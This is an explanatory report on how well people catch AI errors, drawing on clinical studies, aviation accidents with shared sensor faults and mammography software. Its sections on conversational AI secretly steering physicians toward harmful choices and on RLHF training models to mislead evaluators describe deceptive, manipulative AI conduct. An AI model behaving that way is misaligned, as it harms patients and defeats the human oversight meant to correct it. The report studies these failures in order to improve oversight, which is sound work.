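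Ignoring the AI keeps the checker's judgement separate from it but wastes correct advice. Doctors who had planned to prescribe antibiotics were 38% less likely to drop the plan after a negative result if the result came from the AI. Those who ignored the AI often mentioned distrust or not knowing how it worked. Radiologists in the aneurysm study mentioned legal liability, but nobody in this study did, perhaps because Danish doctors rarely face malpractice suits.

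The Danish doctors gave the AI's prediction too little weight on average, but they gave the repeated dipstick result too much. So general scepticism about AI doesn't guarantee that people will avoid correlation neglect. In the first drug experiment, physicians' attitudes towards AI also made no detectable difference to how far they followed the AI's labels.

### What experience protects against

Experience helped most in the aneurysm study, where the false alarms were mostly harmless loops and widenings of blood vessels. A neuroradiologist has seen many of these and can probably recognise one at a glance. More experienced pathologists also relied less on the AI. Each step up a four-step experience scale went with a fall of 0.06 in the weight of advice, which averaged about 0.5. The effect is modest, and it would also lead experienced people to reject some good advice.

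Pathologists who had been more confident when working alone moved their answers less towards the AI's, but those who felt more confident with its help moved theirs further. A checker's confidence after seeing the AI's advice is therefore a poor sign of independent judgement.

Experience seems to help less when the checker can't verify the answer by looking. Physicians in the drug experiments were misled much as internet users were in an earlier version. AI Frontiers reports that years of experience did not reliably predict who would recover from an AI's mistakes, although a dozen licensed nurses are too few to settle the question. In the mammogram experiment mentioned earlier, even very experienced radiologists did much worse when given wrong suggestions.

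Expertise with one tool may not carry over to another. In the Danish experiment, a negative result from either the dipstick or the AI was more informative than a positive one. If a doctor thinks there is a 50% chance of infection, a positive result should raise that estimate to 67%, and a negative one should lower it to 25%. The doctors allowed for this difference with the dipstick, which they had learned in training to use for ruling out infections. With the AI, they treated positive and negative results as equally informative, even though they had been given the same accuracy figures for both tests.

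## What can a checker catch when the AI selects and presents the evidence?

A checker who sees only the AI's summary of a case has less evidence to work with, because the AI selected what to include. Looking at the X-ray itself gives the checker a chance of seeing what the AI missed.

### Two patients with the same summary

Suppose an AI reads the records of patients with a throat infection, writes a short summary of each, and recommends penicillin. A doctor approves or rejects the prescriptions from the summaries alone. For 100 of the patients, the summary lists a sore throat, a fever and no other conditions. Two of these patients are allergic to penicillin, but the AI left out the old hospital letters that mention the allergy.

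Nothing the doctor sees differs between these two patients and the other 98, so the chance of rejection has to be the same for both groups:

| Doctor's policy | Allergic patients protected | Others needlessly refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve everything | 0 of 2 | 0 of 98 |
| Reject half | 1 of 2 on average | 49 of 98 on average |
| Reject everything | 2 of 2 | 98 of 98 |

If the doctor rejects a share q of these prescriptions, they miss a share 1 − q of the allergic patients and needlessly refuse a share q of the others. These two error rates always add up to 100%, as they would if the doctor tossed a coin. Reading the summary more carefully doesn't change this, and neither does asking nine colleagues to read it too.

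The limit applies whenever the summary's text is just as likely for a patient whose allergy the AI omitted as for a patient with no allergy, even if the two summaries aren't worded identically. If the doctor knew that 2% of such summaries omit an allergy, she might have reason to open every record, but she still couldn't tell from the summaries which patients are at risk.

PPC Land reports on research in which omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test or treatment, made up 76.6% of severely harmful errors by medical AI. Doctors can catch some omissions using general medical knowledge. For example, a doctor who knows which test a set of symptoms calls for can notice that the AI didn't suggest it. But if the AI leaves out a patient's past bad reaction to penicillin, the doctor can't infer it from medical training.

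Omissions seem to be a common fault of AI summaries. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of comments from ten physicians. Most of the feedback was positive, but when the physicians found inaccuracies, they reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information. The true share of omissions may be higher, since the physicians could only report the ones they noticed.

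Someone who reads only a summary can't check what it left out, whether a person or an AI wrote it. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, GPT-4 was less likely than clinicians to omit important information when summarizing simulated family doctors' records, so the AI's summary may be safer to read.

### Order, wording and selection

An AI can also influence a decision without hiding anything. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 people to rate four products on a five-point scale, before and after seeing an AI summary and some customer reviews. The researchers edited the summaries to be positive or negative, so a summary sometimes contradicted the reviews. Their statistical model implies that a negative summary lowered ratings by about 1.5 points if people saw it before the reviews, but only 0.6 points if they saw it afterwards.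 The reviews had about the same influence whether they came before or after the summary, so people who read them could still change their minds.

Placement mattered in web searches too. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment with 2,004 people. Participants' attitudes to public issues moved towards the position in the AI summary. The shift was larger when the summary was at the top of the page than when it was in the middle.

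Wording can affect people's judgment even when the facts are the same. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's language alone can lead people to make worse decisions on clinical tasks. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) found that evaluators relied more on surface features, such as fluency and plausible citations, as tasks became denser.

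People who look at more of the evidence may be less affected by how a choice is worded. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) describes a choice between a safe option and a gamble, worded in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. When students opened at most one card of background information, their choices differed by 19 percentage points between the two wordings. When they opened more, there was no clear difference. But the students decided how many cards to open, so those who read more may have been more careful to begin with.

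A list of suggested answers can also lead checkers to consider fewer alternatives. In the earlier experiment with paid raters, committees that saw Sonnet's suggested answers did much worse on the questions Sonnet got wrong than committees that worked without its help.

An AI can also influence a physician through the patient. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients consulted an AI before seeing a physician. The physicians then prescribed less and ordered more tests, in line with the AI's advice. Models from different developers gave advice that varied widely in its caution about medicines, which suggests that the caution partly reflects design choices.

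But AI preparation may not always change decisions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, found no detectable difference in diagnosis, tests or treatment between the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help and the notes of those who didn't, though comparing notes could miss small changes.

With triage, the AI decides which cases a person sees. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and sends a reviewer the 200 cases it is least sure about, which include 60 of the errors. The reviewer catches 54. A test of the reviewer would show a miss rate of 10%, but 46 of the AI's 100 errors get through. Similarly, a rule that sent people only Sonnet's inconsistent answers would have missed the unsafe robot tasks mentioned earlier on which Sonnet gave the same wrong answer every time.

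### Do explanations expose mistakes?

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether an AI's explanations help people see where it went wrong. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. When the AI also highlighted the words that supported its answer, accuracy was 88%. These explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps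 because most people could easily see its mistakes.

Explanations written by language models have a similar effect. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight hard questions each, with two possible answers per question. An AI's answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither:

| Shown with the answer | Accepted a correct answer | Accepted a wrong answer |
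| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The conditional miss rate, in the last column, is very high because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the differences between rows are more informative than the rates themselves.

Medical training doesn't remove the problem. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?*, describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues with 457 clinicians. The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a biased AI, and showing them which parts of the X-ray the AI had used did little to help.

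Bihorac also describes a trial by Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan, in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases after a 20-hour course on AI. Half could consult an AI whose suggestions contained planted errors in three cases. They scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose AI made no such errors. In one case, the AI supported a wrong diagnosis with a muscle test that was not in the file, which the physicians could have noticed because they had the file. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted the AI, so the effect on those who did may have been larger.

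### When the AI steers on purpose

These errors were in individual suggestions. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, tested what happens when an AI pursues a harmful goal throughout a conversation. They recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries, all with expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. Each physician made a series of decisions about real, anonymised cases with the same model. Unknown to them, the model had instructions to steer them towards harmful choices in some cases and correct ones in others.

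| | AI steering towards correct choices | AI steering towards harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions with the harmful AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering.

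The gap of 47 percentage points is measured against an AI that was actively helping, so it is probably larger than the gap from what these physicians would have done alone. The experiment also does not show how often a deployed model would behave like this. But some safety arguments rely on a person to stop an AI with harmful goals, and these physicians had both the expertise and the final say.

### Why training on approval can favour convincing answers

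A model might become more persuasive without anyone intending it. In RLHF, the training on human ratings described earlier, a model earns a reward when raters approve of its answer. Their approval rate is

P(right) × P(approved | right) + P(wrong) × P(approved | wrong)

Training on human approval can raise approval by making more answers right, or by making wrong answers harder to recognise, which increases the raters' conditional miss rate (the share of wrong answers they approve). Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and raters approve 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, for an approval rate of 60%. If 60% of the answers become right, approval rises to 64%. It also rises to 64% if the model gets no better but raters approve 48% of its wrong answers. The reward is the same, but wrong answers that raters approve make up 16% of all answers in the first case and 24% in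 the second. On questions that are too hard for the model to answer correctly, training can raise approval only by making wrong answers harder to recognise.

*RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (Filan, 2024) discusses deceptive inflation, a version of this problem in which an AI makes its results look better than they are to a person who sees only part of what it did.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for the effect in two small models, one that answered questions about long stories and one that wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, evaluators approved more of the output, although its correctness barely improved. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the story task and from 47% to 70% in another, and the share of wrong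 programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%.

Later work casts doubt on these figures. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the original study's code and found that the reward model for the story task never received the story. Without it, the reward model can't prefer a right answer to an equally well-argued wrong one, just as the doctor can't pick out the allergic patients. The model being trained received only the beginning of each story, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

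When the three researchers supplied the full stories and used a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one version of the story task and did not redo the human evaluations, and they accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. Even so, the increases Wen and colleagues measured are a poor estimate of how much ordinary training misleads people.

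*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, but empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and misleading half-truths all became more common in a marketplace scenario. These four measures describe the model's language, so they don't show how many people it would have fooled.

### Presentation that helps the checker

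Source links and contradictory explanations can help people catch an AI's errors. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, links to sources cut acceptance of wrong answers by ten percentage points when there was no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent). One contradictory explanation claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. This clue is only available if the AI contradicts itself, and Wen and colleagues noticed that their model's arguments for wrong answers became more consistent after RLHF.

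Links to exact passages can also save time. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes summaries for patients with heart failure in which key details link to the original documents. In a pilot study, physicians who relied on these summaries often finished reviewing a record faster, without losing accuracy.

Links let the reader check what the summary says, but they don't help the reader notice that an allergy was left out. The heart failure summaries partly address this by answering a fixed list of questions about each patient. If such a list includes allergies, an omission can leave a blank, and the doctor knows to look further. This doesn't work if the AI writes "none" instead of leaving the blank.

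The evidence that showing opposing arguments helps is weaker. In a pilot study, Bansal and colleagues found that people were less inclined to accept the AI's wrong answers when it highlighted evidence for both answers. In the main study, this made no significant difference to overall accuracy. An opposing argument also can't reveal a fact that the AI left out of both sides.

### The price of looking at the original

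A checker who sees the original evidence can catch what the AI left out if the evidence contains the missing fact and the checker has time to find it. The evaluators in the story task could see the story, but it was about 5,000 tokens long, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, and they had three minutes each. Even before the model was trained with RLHF, they misjudged more than 40% of its answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

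Checkers also have to use the access they have, and in the study with source links, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. People rejected 37% of the wrong answers when they clicked and 24% when they didn't. They also spent longer on each question when they clicked (2.1 minutes instead of 1.1). Participants chose whether to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

In the study of simulated family-practice records, clinicians took a median of 7 minutes and 8 seconds to read one in full, which is most of a standard 10-minute British appointment. At that speed, a doctor would need almost 12 hours to read the records of all 100 patients with throat infections and find the two allergies. Checking only the allergy list would be much quicker, but it would miss an allergy that appears only in an old letter. Reading ten records chosen at random would take about 70 minutes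 and would probably miss both allergic patients, but a clinic that did this regularly would learn how often the summaries leave out something important.

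## What happened when pilots cross-checked instruments fed by the same fault?

Airlines train an airliner's two pilots to compare readings from their separate instruments. If the captain's altimeter shows 5,000 feet and the first officer's shows 7,000, at least one of them is wrong. On a Boeing 737 freighter, according to Australia's transport safety bureau (ATSB), four probes on the nose feed two separate computers, which drive the captain's and first officer's displays. A standby altimeter has its own openings in the fuselage.

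The comparison helps only if whatever spoils one reading leaves the other alone. Several airliners have crashed after shared-input failures, when it didn't. Four kinds of sensor matter in these accidents:

| Sensor | What it measures | What depends on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Static port | Pressure of the surrounding air | Altitude and airspeed |
| Pitot tube | Pressure of the oncoming air | Airspeed |
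| Angle-of-attack vane | Angle at which air meets the plane | Stall warning and automatic stall protection |
| Radio altimeter | Height above the ground, by radio echo | Ground warnings and automatic landing functions |

### Aeroperú 603: asking the controller

On the night of 2 October 1996, a Boeing 757 left Lima for Santiago with 70 people on board. According to the investigators' findings in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 757-23A N52AW, Wednesday 2 October 1996*, maintenance staff had put masking tape over the three static ports on the left side before washing and polishing the plane, and forgot to remove it. Later inspections, including the pilots' walk-around, also missed the tape.

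If a static port is partly blocked, pressure changes reach the instruments late. The altimeter then reads too low in a climb and too high in a descent, and the airspeed reading is also wrong. The pilots soon realised they couldn't trust their instruments, so they asked the controller in Lima for their altitude.

The altitude on the controller's radar screen came from the plane's transponder, which got it from the plane's own static system, according to Ladkin, a computer scientist who collected reports on the accident. The controller seemed to be an independent check because he was a different person in a different building, but he was giving the pilots the same error they saw on their instruments. According to *Aeroperú Flight 603*, neither he nor the pilots realised this. The radar did measure the plane's position over the ground, so he was an independent source for that but not for its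 height.

The plane hit the sea at 260 knots while the captain's instruments showed 450 knots and 9,500 feet. Everyone on board died.

*B752, en-route, vicinity Chancay Peru, 1996* notes that the radio altimeter and the ground-proximity warning were working, but that the pilots did not act on them. The pilots may have doubted both because they were also getting warnings that they were flying too slowly and too fast, and had no simple way to tell which alarms depended on the blocked ports.

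### XL Airways 888T: two frozen vanes

An Airbus A320 crashed off the French coast near Perpignan on 27 November 2008, killing all seven people on board. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that three days earlier, workers had rinsed the plane without properly covering its angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into at least two of the three sensors and froze at high altitude. The sensor vanes serving the captain's and first officer's systems stuck within about half a degree of each other, at an angle normal for cruising.

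According to the French investigators, the BEA, there was no warning because the two vanes had stuck at almost the same time and the same angle, so the monitoring system detected no fault. Albright (2016), a pilot, quotes this explanation.

The pilots were testing the plane before its return to its owner. One test was to slow down until the automatic stall protection took over. They did this at about 3,000 feet, although the Airbus manual for such tests specified 14,000. The protection never activated, because the frozen vanes kept indicating a safe angle.

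The pilots could compare their airspeed with the minimum speeds on the display, but the computers calculated those minimums from the frozen vanes. As the plane slowed, the displayed minimums fell in proportion, so the speed never appeared to reach them. The test programme listed the correct minimum speeds for the plane's weight, but nobody read them out. The third vane was working and set off the stall warning at 99 knots, about a minute before the plane crashed.

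The pilots also missed a clue from an unrelated calculation. One computer estimated the plane's weight from the angle of attack, and another from the takeoff weight and the fuel burned. The two estimates disagreed, and the crew got a message to check the weight. The second estimate didn't use the vanes, so it could reveal an error that comparing the vanes would miss.

### When two wrong sensors outvote a right one

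A similar fault in 2014 ended better. An Airbus A321 with 109 people on board was climbing out of Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze at about 4.5 degrees. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) from the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators, the computers averaged all three readings and rejected any sensor that differed from the average by more than a set amount.

Suppose the true angle is 1.5 degrees and two frozen sensors read 4.5. The average is 3.5, so the working sensor is 2 degrees off the average and each frozen one is 1 degree off. When two sensors agree and a third differs, the third is always twice as far from the average. Rejecting the reading farthest from the average therefore protects a plane from one bad sensor, but it removes the good sensor when the other two give the same wrong reading.

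On this flight the stall protection pushed the nose down, and the plane was soon losing 4,000 feet a minute. The computers rejected the working sensor, and a fault message also pointed to it. The captain stopped the descent by pulling his sidestick all the way back. The crew then had to keep pulling for most of an hour.

Technicians on the ground first suggested switching off the unit connected to the working sensor, which didn't help. After looking at the individual readings, they suggested that the other two sensors might be frozen. The crew switched off a unit connected to one of those sensors, which disabled the stall protection, and the plane flew normally again. The technicians had no better sensors than the crew, but they had each sensor's reading and considered that the majority might be wrong.

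### Two crashes in which good information was available

Comparison did expose the fault on Air France 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice crystals had obstructed its pitot tubes. The Flight Safety Foundation, summarising the BEA's final report, says the flight control system rejected the unreliable data, as designed. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings.

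The crew of Air France Flight 447 could still have used the plane's pitch and engine power, and the stall warning sounded. But the pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the plane climbed steeply and lost speed. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither copilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and neither had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude. The computers had detected that the airspeed readings were wrong, but the crew still needed another way to control the plane.

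Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, a Boeing 737, crashed near Amsterdam in February 2009 after a fault in a single sensor. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the left radio altimeter showed a height of −8 feet during the approach. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, used that reading and cut the engines to idle as if the plane were about to touch down. The autopilot used the right altimeter, which was working, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. It raised the nose to keep the plane on the approach path, which slowed the plane down.

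In a human-factors analysis of the crash, which killed nine people, Dekker (2023) notes that no warning light or message alerted the crew to the altimeter fault. But the airspeed indicators were working and showed the speed falling. According to the timeline in AeroSafety World (2010), the crew had about a minute and a half between the loss of power and the stall warning. Three pilots were in the cockpit because the first officer was still in training and, according to SKYbrary's *B738, vicinity Amsterdam Netherlands, 2009*, the airline required an extra safety pilot.

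The Turkish Airlines pilots had an independent source in front of them and did not use it in time, whereas instruments that shared a faulty input misled the Aeroperú crew. Giving a checker better evidence would help with the Aeroperú problem but not necessarily with the Turkish Airlines one.

### Why agreement can prove so little

The Lima controller could not independently check the Aeroperú pilots' altitude because both got it from the same source. The XL Airways plane had separate sensors, but the same rinse had disabled two of them.

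Shared causes can make simultaneous failures much more common. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of two sensors fails by itself on one flight in 1,000, and that careless washing makes both fail in the same way on one flight in 10,000. Over a million flights, a disagreement alert would go off about 2,000 times, nearly always because one sensor had failed. It would stay silent on the 100 or so flights on which careless washing had made both fail. If the sensors could fail only independently, both would fail together on about one flight in a million.

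Making each sensor ten times more reliable would cut alerts to about 200, but on 100 flights both sensors would still be wrong and agree with each other. Only better washing, or a check that doesn't depend on those sensors, would reduce that number.

### Did two-person crews catch more?

Accident reports can't show how often a second pilot prevents a crash, because investigators mostly study flights that went wrong. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier instead studied automation bias in simulated flights.

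Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students had to steer, follow a map and watch gauges. Half had a computer aid that announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. They knew the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. But those with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 out of six false instructions, even though the gauges or map contradicted them.

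A second experiment compared 48 two-person crews with 48 students working alone. Everyone had the aid, which again missed six events and gave six false instructions. The crews did not do significantly better. Across all the groups, participants missed an average of 1.85 (31%) of the six events the aid missed and followed an average of 3.25 of the six false instructions.

If two people each miss 31% of events and their misses are independent, both will miss the same event only about 10% of the time. With 48 crews, a difference between 31% and 10% should have been easy to detect. One limitation is that the copilots could not give the instruments their full attention, because they also had to solve multiplication problems that stood in for a real copilot's other duties. Two people who divide their attention in this way may both rely on the computer to do the monitoring.

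Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions had no clear effect, and neither did putting the word "Verify" on the screen. Students who learned specifically about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 false instructions, compared with 3.84 after the usual training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

These results come from students doing a simplified task. NASA ran a parallel study with professional pilots, but only in two-person crews. The crews made these errors too, but the study couldn't show whether a pilot working alone would make more.

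In another experiment, 70 students imagined that a computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. Skitka told them how reliable each source was, and they generally chose the more reliable one. She concluded that people who follow bad advice often haven't looked at the contrary evidence, rather than having dismissed it. Weighing evidence is much easier in a written scenario than in a busy cockpit, so the same people might do it less well in flight.

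Pilots' own accounts may not reveal whether they checked their instruments. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied professional pilots in simulators and found that they were likely to remember seeing cues they expected but that had not been there. Pilots who felt personally accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempts to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect on performance.

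### What engineers and airlines do about it

Physically separate sensors protect against local damage. For example, Code7700 describes a 1996 accident in which investigators thought mud or insect debris had probably blocked a pitot tube while the plane was parked. An insect nest in one tube doesn't block the others. Separation protects much less against ice, washing or maintenance crews taping over sensors, because these can affect several sensors on the same day.

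Disagreement alerts compare the readings when the pilots are too busy to do it themselves. Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)* gives the thresholds for one Boeing 737. A message appears if the two airspeeds differ by more than 5 knots for at least five seconds, or if the two angles of attack differ by more than 10 degrees for at least ten seconds. The frozen vanes on the XL Airways plane were about half a degree apart, so an alert like this would not have triggered. Even when an alert works, it doesn't show the crew which reading is right.

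Comparing a reading with a different physical quantity can expose an error that similar sensors share. A radio altimeter doesn't use air pressure, so tape over a static port can't affect it. The weight calculation on the XL Airways plane was valuable for the same reason. These checks are often less precise, but a rough independent reading would have been far more useful to the Aeroperú pilots than an exact copy of their own reading.

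Pitch-and-power procedures let pilots fly when they can't trust any airspeed reading. At a given weight and altitude, each combination of nose angle and engine setting produces a roughly known speed, which pilots can look up in a table. The crew of the A321 from Bilbao used such a table to confirm that their airspeed was correct, but their handbook had no procedure for the frozen vanes. Airbus later issued one in which the crew switches off two of the three air-data units, which turns off the faulty stall protection without the crew having to work out which sensor is right.

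Other measures deal with the shared causes directly. Lopez reports that after the Aeroperú crash, American accident investigators asked for conspicuous warning flags on static-port covers. A US Department of Transportation rule for the A320 family requires flight-control software that is better at detecting when several angle-of-attack sensors are blocked at once.

### How far does the comparison with AI text go?

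Suppose an AI prepares a payment from an emailed invoice on which a fraudster has changed the account number. A clerk compares the payment with the invoice, sees that they match and approves it. Like the Lima controller, the clerk is relying on the same bad data as the system being checked. Asking a second clerk to look at the invoice wouldn't help, but phoning the supplier on a number from an old contract would. Doctors who all read the same AI summary have the same problem.

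The simulator results also seem relevant. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that automation bias can erode a user's ability to control an AI system. But the 41% miss rate comes from a particular task with gauges and shouldn't be applied to someone editing a report.

The comparison is weakest when the shared fault is a belief. An engineer can trace the wiring from a sensor to every display that uses it, but nobody can map a misconception shared by a doctor and a model in the same way. The misconception is also much harder to switch off than a faulty sensor if it is part of how both of them interpret every case.

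Text is also harder to compare automatically than instrument readings. If two airspeed readings differ by 20 knots, at least one is wrong. But two accurate summaries may have few words in common, and two summaries that share a false sentence may differ in every other sentence. Unlike a frozen vane, a language model can also write a convincing argument for its wrong answer.

The person checking text has an easier job in one way. The Air France pilots had to keep flying while they worked out what was wrong, but a clerk can usually hold a payment until the supplier answers the phone, if the employer allows time for the call.

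## What has breast cancer screening learned from pairing readers with computers?

Breast screening services follow the women they examine and learn later who had cancer. They can therefore count the cross-checks that succeeded as well as those that failed, whereas accident investigators mostly see the failures.

The British programme invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram, a set of breast X-rays, every three years. A reader, usually a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer, decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the readers recall, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they don't recall. If ten women in 1,000 have cancer, readers with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97% will recall eight of the ten, along with about 30 healthy women. An interval cancer is one found after a clear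 result but before the next screening round. Only some interval cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram.

In Britain, two people read each mammogram (double reading), and other readers make the final decision if necessary (arbitration). Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, studied two London centres with different arbitration rules. One arbitrates only when the two readers disagree, and the other whenever either reader wants to recall the woman.

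Double reading is blind when the second reader cannot see the first reader's opinion. Xi and Golden (2026), in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, note that British services differ in whether they use blind or non-blind reading. A blind second reader may still miss the same cancer because it is faint, but cannot be influenced by a colleague's decision to pass the mammogram.

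Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested non-blind reading. Radiologists saw the marks of a first reader, either a colleague or an AI, and then made the final decision. When the first reader had found the cancer, the radiologists missed it in 13 of 316 readings (4%). When the first reader had missed it, the radiologists also missed it in 32 of 52 (62%). Part of this gap must come from some cancers being harder to see than others. The study had no blind second readings, so it can't show how much came from the first reader's influence.

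Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, distinguish three roles for AI. It can replace one of the two readers as an independent reader. It can triage mammograms by risk so that the riskier ones get more attention. Or it can be a concurrent aid, showing radiologists its marks or scores before they decide. An independent AI reader can influence people only at arbitration, while a concurrent aid can influence every reading.

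### Older software missed many of the same cancers as people

The first widely studied aid was computer-aided detection (CAD), the marking software described earlier. In a British trial of one CAD product, 50 readers examined 180 cases, including 60 cancers, both with and without the software. On average, it made no significant difference to their sensitivity or specificity.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, went back to the trial's data and separated the cancers that the software had marked from those it had missed:

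| Share of cancers that readers missed | Software marked the cancer | Software missed the cancer | All cancers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without CAD | 14% | 57% | 25% |
| With CAD | 12% | 59% | 24% |

The top row shows that the readers' errors were correlated with the software's even though the readers had not seen its marks. The software missed about a quarter of the cancers, and so did the average reader. If their errors had been independent, about 6% of the cancers would have been missed by both, but 14% were. These figures give a phi correlation of about 0.43, close to the 0.41 between Claude Sonnet and the committees of online raters described earlier.

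That figure comes from professionals working in their own field, though the software is long out of date. The trial's organisers also deliberately mixed easy and hard cancers, which tends to raise the correlation.

The software could still have reduced the share of cancers missed from 25% to 14% if readers had recalled every woman whose cancer it marked and otherwise decided as they did without it. They didn't recall all of these women, partly because most of the software's marks were false. An earlier study of the same product had counted about two marks per case. Readers got used to dismissing false marks and dismissed some correct ones too.

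They also took the absence of marks as reassurance. Among healthy women whose mammograms had no marks, the rate of false recalls fell from 15.5% to 9.7% when readers used CAD. This helped those women, but the designers had meant the marks only to draw attention to an area. One reader, looking at a marked mammogram of a dense breast, said "without the prompt I'd probably let it go".

### Did the software help some readers and hinder others?

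Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, broke down the same trial's results by reader skill and how hard each cancer was to detect. They measured skill as a reader's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 when working without CAD. Someone who recalls women at random scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. They measured a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD.

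With computer-aided detection (CAD), the 44 less skilled readers' detection rate for the 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points, while the six most skilled readers' rate for the 15 harder cancers fell by 14.5 points.

A plausible reason is that the software was weakest where skilled readers had most to offer. It marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the harder ones, while the six best readers found 40% of the harder ones unaided. A skilled reader with a faint suspicion would often have seen no mark to support it. (The paper's counts of marked cancers don't quite agree with each other, but the gap between easy and hard cases is too wide for that to matter.)

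The loss among the best readers is quite uncertain. The estimate comes from about 90 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.4 to 25.7 points. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after looking at the data and call the analysis exploratory. The six readers were also classed as the best because they did well without CAD, so some of them may have been lucky in that session. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this had little effect, because readers' skill scores were only weakly related to their sensitivity. The original trial had found no evidence that CAD affected able and less able readers differently.

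### A test in which the software missed two cancers in three

The sequential model of a reader with a computer aid, described earlier, requires an estimate of how often the reader fails when the software has failed. The trial had too few such cases to give a good one. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore assembled 60 cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. Thirty were cancers, and the software had missed 20 of them, leaving nine unmarked and marking only the wrong places on the other 11.

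Twenty readers from the earlier trial examined these cases with CAD. They found only 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% for readers using CAD in the trial. The researchers couldn't tell whether the software had misled them or the cancers were just hard to see, so they gave the same cases to 19 other readers without CAD:

| Share of cancers found | With CAD | Without CAD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software marked the cancer (10) | 81% | 90% |
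| Software marked only the wrong places (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Software made no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| All 30 cancers | 52% | 68% |

Both explanations seem to be partly right. Experienced readers later judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram. Excluding those six, the figures for all cancers are 61% with CAD and 73% without. On the full set, the conditional miss rate was about 61% with CAD and 43% without.

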